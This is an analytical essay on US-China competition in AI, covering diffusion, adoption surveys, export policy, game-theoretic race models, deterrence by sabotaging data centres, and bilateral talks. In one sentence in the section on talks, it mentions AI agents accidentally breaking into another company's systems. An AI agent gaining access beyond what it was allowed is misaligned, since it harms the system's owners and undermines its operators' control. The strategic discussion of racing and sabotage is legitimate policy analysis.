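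Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because China has weaknesses in software engineering and in companies' use of technology that its research spending and patent counts hide. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* introduces his work with the same point, that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. If Ding is right, the United States has an advantage besides its models, which it would keep even if a Chinese developer released a better one.

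Ding's reviewers raise several objections. Daniel Drezner says the theory explains the past better than the future, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He adds that diffusion can take decades, far longer than most politicians plan for. David Kang argues that Japan failed for the simpler reason that it had far fewer people than the United States. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s. China's GDP is now about 65 percent of America's, or roughly 16 percent per person.

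Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection to Ding's theory that matters most for AI. They ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's theory depends on a shortage of people who can adapt a technology to new uses. If models can do that work themselves, a country with the best models may need fewer engineers. Steam engines also didn't help design better steam engines, so Ding's historical cases are a poor guide to a world in which AI does much of the research on AI.

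### How widely each country uses AI

Estimates of the share of American firms using AI range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed small American firms for *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs also surveyed small American firms, and The Tribune reported the results in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

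| Survey | Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | Firms with at least 250 employees | Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | About 13% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | Firms with at least 250 employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 41% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | Firms with 20 to 49 employees | The same | 24% |
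| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Small American businesses | Any use | 66% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme | Any use | 86% |

The apparent tripling among large firms comes partly from the new question, which the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025. Under the old wording, a factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no. Use has also grown under the new wording, from 18 to 22 percent of all firms in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Goldman Sachs figure is high because people who sign up for a business course are unusually keen to try new methods.

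Most of this use is shallow. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18 percent of the businesses using AI, or about 15 percent of the whole sample, had fully integrated it into their core operations. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives who answered their survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

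Comparable figures for Chinese firms are scarce. A 2024 survey for the software company SAS found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. But 24 percent of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese. The survey is old by AI standards, and SAS sells AI software, but it shows the same gap between trying AI and relying on it as the American data.

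Figures for consumers conflict even more. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of that year only about 16 percent of working-age people in China used it, compared with 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft starts from data on its own products, so it probably misses many users of Doubao and Qianwen. The official count includes anyone who has used such a service, however rarely.

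China is clearly ahead in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States, although China's manufacturing output is worth less than twice as much as America's. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and need no frontier model. But installing them gives Chinese manufacturers machines, suppliers and technicians to build on if models become good enough to control robots in unfamiliar situations.

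Mitre and Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that innovation alone is not enough. They say the United States also has to bring AI into its armed forces, spread it through the economy, get other countries to build on American technology and avoid a race to cut corners on safety. They think the country is much weaker in these four areas than in models. For example, the Pentagon buys new technology slowly, while China requires its civilian and military sectors to work together.

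Kahl and Ding agree that the use of AI matters but disagree about which country leads in it. Ding looks mainly at software and skills, while Kahl and Mitre look mainly at factories and government, so they could both be right. Kahl and Mitre want tax credits and grants for AI in manufacturing, along with retraining for workers who lose their jobs. Those measures cost public money, and a country could adopt them with either light or strict rules on AI models.

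### Whether permissive rules speed adoption

Supporters of light regulation argue that businesses try a new tool sooner when they don't have to consult a lawyer first, and some experimental evidence supports them. In *Does Information about AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) chose at random which American managers would see information about possible AI regulations. Those who saw it cared more about safety and bias than those who didn't, but planned to use less AI.

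Stated plans can differ from later decisions, and the managers answered before ChatGPT existed. The experiment also could not measure how rules might affect customers, who might buy more from a company whose AI they trusted.

Cost matters most for small firms. Six in ten small businesses told the Chamber of Commerce that they worried about lawsuits and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey paid nothing for AI or less than $100 a month. Economists estimated that complying with California's rules on automated decisions would cost $33,000, and a business spending $1,200 a year on AI would probably give it up before paying that much. California exempts smaller businesses, which avoids most such cases, and its frontier safety law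 places no duties on a business that only uses a chatbot.

The other side argues that people avoid technology they don't trust. In a 2025 survey by the public relations company Edelman, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. China regulates chatbots more strictly, so strict rules don't prevent trust, though they may not cause it. Chinese respondents have seen decades of rapid growth from new technology, and some may hesitate to criticise something the government promotes.

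In a 2023 survey of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as independent checks. This may overstate demand for such checks, because KPMG sells them and people who say they want a certificate may still choose the cheapest app. The answers are more believable for hospitals and banks, where a mistake can do serious harm and the buyer can't easily test the product.

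Unclear liability can also deter buyers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The following year the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A company that can't insure an AI tool may delay adopting it. Lawmakers could help speed adoption by adding a rule that settles who pays when AI causes harm.

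Law is probably not the main obstacle to using AI for most firms. Goldman Sachs found that a lack of technical expertise held back deeper use among rural businesses, and 74 percent of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it. Congress would solve neither problem by displacing state law, and Ding's theory also suggests that training would help more. But broad rules on using AI probably discourage some small firms, as Colorado's original law might have. Safety rules for frontier developers should have almost no direct effect on adoption, and could slightly increase it if they made customers more confident.

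### Open-weight models abroad

Most countries will never have a frontier developer, so they have to decide whose technology to build on. Chinese companies compete largely with cheap open-weight models. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, can download one, adapt it to local languages and run it on its own servers without sending data to China or the United States. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* finds that such models appeal to many countries despite the risks, especially where there is no American alternative.

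Chinese models are popular with people who can choose freely among models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Gul reports that within a year of their first release, Xiaomi's models handled nearly a fifth of all text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can easily switch between models. By the end of June 2026, Meituan's LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, was among the three most used models there.

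These shares exaggerate China's position. One company's software can download the same model thousands of times, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price. Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never use OpenRouter. Chinese companies also have trouble serving users from their own data centres. NDTV reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had almost exhausted its computing capacity. But anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so shortages in China do not stop Chinese models from spreading.

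Open weights give Beijing limited influence. Programmers who learn to use Qwen may keep using it, and a model trained to repeat official Chinese positions may pass some of them on to foreign users. However, China can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The ministry in Nairobi could also run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, in which case American companies would earn most of the money.

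That possibility complicates David Sacks's definition of success, which Kahl and Mitre quote: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack includes everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. A country can buy each layer from a different supplier, so the United States could win easily in chips and lose in models.

Washington could also reduce the use of Chinese models at home. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that American officials were debating in July whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. A ban would remove some security risks, but it would also deprive American start-ups of cheap models and so slow the adoption of AI.

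### The American AI Exports Program

The government's main effort to spread American AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package that includes hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats promote the packages, and that chosen deals get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The chosen groups get help finding customers but no contracts.

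Companies had submitted 78 applications, which a Commerce official said was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that former officials had expected far more. The number of applications matters little until foreign customers buy something. On 30 November the department was due to open a second route for companies that have found a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires. This should suit buyers better, since few countries want to replace everything at once.

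*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government may approve deals companies would have made anyway. This is a serious risk because, according to IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, the government has neither the money nor the diplomats to support sales everywhere. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends concentrating on "swing markets", where private companies invest less than American interests would justify. Kahl and Mitre find the same underinvestment in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

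The Gulf states need such help less, since they have plenty of money and already want American chips. Sacks cited the need to win the AI race when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts. That November the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

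The United States can get concessions in return for deals like those in the Gulf. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Buyers of American chips also need replacements every few years, so American officials keep some leverage after the first sale. But these deals put more of the world's compute in countries that could later side with China or secretly let Chinese companies use it.

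Foreign sales also pay for American research and data centres. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, sees an advantage in moving early, while China is still increasing its chip production. Once a country's engineers have built their software around American systems, switching to Huawei would be expensive. Huawei is also short of chips, so American exporters face little competition for now.

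AI exports appeal to Washington because they give it leverage over buyers, but that leverage also worries the buyers. On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 groups, it issued the rule on rented chips. Katten explains that this rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. A Malaysian official who hears promises of faster approvals and then learns of that requirement has a good reason to keep a Chinese alternative.

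American rules on developers probably have much less effect on these choices than price, export licences and openness. Disclosure and audits cost too little to change what a foreign customer pays. An independent safety audit might help an American company sell to a cautious bank or ministry, though nobody has measured this. Other countries' rules matter more. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* argues that the United States will lose deals if it dismisses its partners' right to regulate and tax.

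Licensing would be a bigger threat to American influence abroad, especially if it covered open-weight models. Officials would have good reason to be strictest with those, because nobody can recall the weights after release. American companies might then stop publishing strong open models, and countries that want to run a model themselves would be left with mostly Chinese ones.

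## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The value of the American lead depends partly on whether the United States and China are in a race. In a race, the competitors want to reach the same goal, the prize depends on who gets there first, and each adjusts its speed to the other's. The contest to land people on the Moon in the 1960s met all three conditions.

Coming second does less harm in ordinary economic competition than in a race. Boeing and Airbus can both sell aircraft in the same year, and the company that launches a model second still earns money from it. An arms race has no finish line. Before 1914 Britain and Germany each built more battleships because the other did, and no ship could settle the contest for good. Premise 5 is strongest if arriving a few months late in AI would be a serious disadvantage.

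### What each country wants

People who say the United States and China are in a race usually think the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person, might follow soon after. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the usual American view as a belief that whoever builds AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

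Beijing's published plans put little emphasis on AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't put the country's compute under central control, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

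Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China was running several AI races, including one for more efficient models.

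Some evidence does point to a race. In 2017 Beijing set a goal of leading in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is "a strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's proposed export controls on model weights also suggest that officials now see the best models as strategic assets. China could also have a secret programme that its published plans don't mention, although the chips would be hard to hide.

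Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it does little to weaken premise 4. A government that wants AI for factories, hospitals and weapons will keep improving it whether or not its leaders believe in AGI. China's priorities are a better reason to doubt that it will suddenly put everything into a sprint to superintelligence than to doubt premise 4.

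American companies also had reasons to exaggerate. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". These cases are reasons to check what companies say about China, though a warning that benefits a company can still be true. The critics aren't neutral either, since Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

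### The value of being first

The military argument for a race is that sufficiently advanced AI would give one country a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Rendall and colleagues, traces this term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination. For example, AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The enemy could then no longer deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence.

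Hacking is a more immediate reason to want to be first. A country with the best model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before a rival finds the same flaws, or use the flaws to attack the rival. Anthropic was able to give defenders this head start when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A six-month lead gives defenders up to six months to make repairs, a valuable but temporary advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November 2026, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

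If AI research were automated, a six-month lead would produce a wider gap in ability, but the gap might not be permanent. If models doubled in ability every month and China followed the same path six months behind, American models would be 64 times (2^6) as capable as Chinese ones. The ratio would stay the same while both kept doubling, and shrink once American progress ran into a limit, such as a shortage of chips. The lead would become permanent only if the United States used its advantage to do something China could not undo.

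The fullest case against the idea of a race is *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026). They argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge spreads to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between models, so the company with the best model may not keep them for long.

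They also doubt that automated research would create a lasting lead, because most technologies bring diminishing returns and the final limits are likely to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, some of which China has in abundance. This is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has seen fully automated AI research, so past technologies are a weak guide to it.

Arbel and Tokson concede that the United States and its allies have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers can't learn from a paper. Frontier AI depends on ideas, which spread quickly, and on advanced chips, which don't. The American lead in compute should therefore last longer than any lead in training methods.

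Arbel and Tokson think a country could win an AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what good it does to reach AGI a year or two early and then stand by while China catches up. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies use their military superiority, together with offers to share AI's economic benefits, to persuade other countries to join them. The plan would work only if the lead lasted long enough for negotiations and a nuclear-armed China gave in.

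A lead in AI has value even though the race has no finish line. A country that is always six months behind in hacking is always exposed to attacks it can't yet anticipate. The competition looks more like an arms race than a sprint, so a lead the United States can sustain is better than one it gains by cutting corners for a few months.

The remaining condition for a race is that rivals respond to each other's speed. American developers clearly respond to one another's. Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The race between companies fits the definition better. The US government reacts to Chinese models, as it did to DeepSeek's R1, but the Chinese government seems to react more to American restrictions than to the pace of American releases.

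### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
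- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity.

When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.8 and a Chinese team has 0.6. Each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If the American team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the Chinese team could beat it with a safety level just below 0.3. That would give the Chinese team almost a 30 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The American team therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2. The Chinese team could then only draw level by taking no precautions at all,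 and it would gain nothing from that because disaster would be certain. The American team wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*,

where Δ is its lead in capability and *s* can't exceed 1. Halving enmity to 0.5 would raise the American team's safety to 0.4 and cut the chance of disaster to 60 percent. Doubling its lead to 0.4 would do the same. The model therefore gives some support both to people who want a larger American lead and to people who want better relations with China.

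The teams behave differently if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When two teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*). For *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1.

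If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), and weak teams take the most risk. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
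| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is lower when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more than risk-taking in developing the technology. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against many others.

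The most surprising result is that competition is safest when no team knows where it stands relative to its rivals. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. This suggests that published comparisons of American and Chinese models could make competition more dangerous. But governments also need information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and the model doesn't include agreements.

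Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for states. The model has one winner and one AI, but a second country can build its own AI a few months later. It treats the teams' capabilities as independent, but Chinese developers learn from American models. It also assumes that every team knows the chance of disaster. A government that thought there was no danger would give up safety even when enmity was low, and one that feared disaster more would hold back.

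The teams also don't correspond to countries. Several American companies compete with each other and with several Chinese ones, and they probably don't all feel the same enmity toward each other. A government can change the contest by requiring all its own developers to take the same precautions, so that none gains by skipping them. Some precautions also don't slow developers much. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts, though the reasons behind them also apply to states.

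### The security dilemma

Two countries can make each other less safe even when neither wants a fight. In a security dilemma, one country acts to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and the first country treats the response as proof that it was right to worry. The United States restricts chip exports to China to protect its lead. China sees an attempt to hold it down and funds its own chip industry, which American officials then cite as a reason for tighter restrictions.

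Talk of a race can start or worsen this cycle. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after Trump published his action plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. Experts whose essays appear in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also fear that calling AI an arms race could turn it into one.

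It is hard to tell how much talk of a race matters. Chip controls would alarm Beijing even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race, and American fears grew partly out of China's 2017 AI plan. Politer speeches would probably help only if officials also acted less threateningly.

AI makes the dilemma worse because its power is hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles or aircraft, but two governments could look at the same models and disagree about which side was stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might enter a war expecting to win, or that one might strike early because it feared a sudden breakthrough. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability.

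Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2026 instructions for bringing AI into military systems, in which he wrote that "speed wins" and told Pentagon officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what people intend. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Hegseth was choosing a lower *s* to get a higher score.

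He could be right about some tools. A program that sorts maintenance records can make mistakes without killing anyone, and a long approval process for it would waste time. Applying his reasoning to weapons is much more dangerous. If one side's drones choose targets in seconds, the other has a reason to stop waiting for human approval, and an error could start a fight before either government understood what had happened. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

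Hegseth's argument also concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which depends mostly on how the Pentagon buys and tests it. A country could require audits of frontier developers and still buy their models quickly.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to dominating others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking it and if necessary by attacking its data centres. In their view, this threat would deter any state from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think rivals would sabotage it. Wang is a surprising co-author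 because in January 2025, as head of Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

The proposal addresses a problem that many supporters of racing ignore. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, Beijing would have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished building it, so racing becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows.

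Deterrence by sabotage would be fragile, though. China would have to detect the project in time, and training runs are much easier to hide than nuclear tests. It would also have to do lasting damage, but developers can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and destroying a data centre doesn't erase what its engineers know. An attack on American soil could also lead to war, which the threat was supposed to prevent.

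The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. If the first country to deploy AGI could prevent retaliation, each side would want to launch its system before it was safe. This objection depends on the assumption that the first mover would gain an overwhelming advantage. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead is temporary, countries have less reason to launch early or sabotage rivals.

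### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The channel could be useful in an emergency. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

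Its value depends on details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the two governments had defined what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. Chan told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. If he is right, the lead has some diplomatic value, at least while Trump believes in it.

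Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

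The next day, Bessent described one specific agreement on American television, but his wording left its scope unclear. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Even the narrower promise would go beyond the one President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance. Human involvement may also add little control if a person has only five seconds to approve a computer's choice.

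Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Before Shenzhen, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is the most useful item for the argument over American regulation. If both countries then required similar tests, American developers would lose less of their lead by testing carefully. By early December the two governments had promised to cooperate but had not announced any shared tests.
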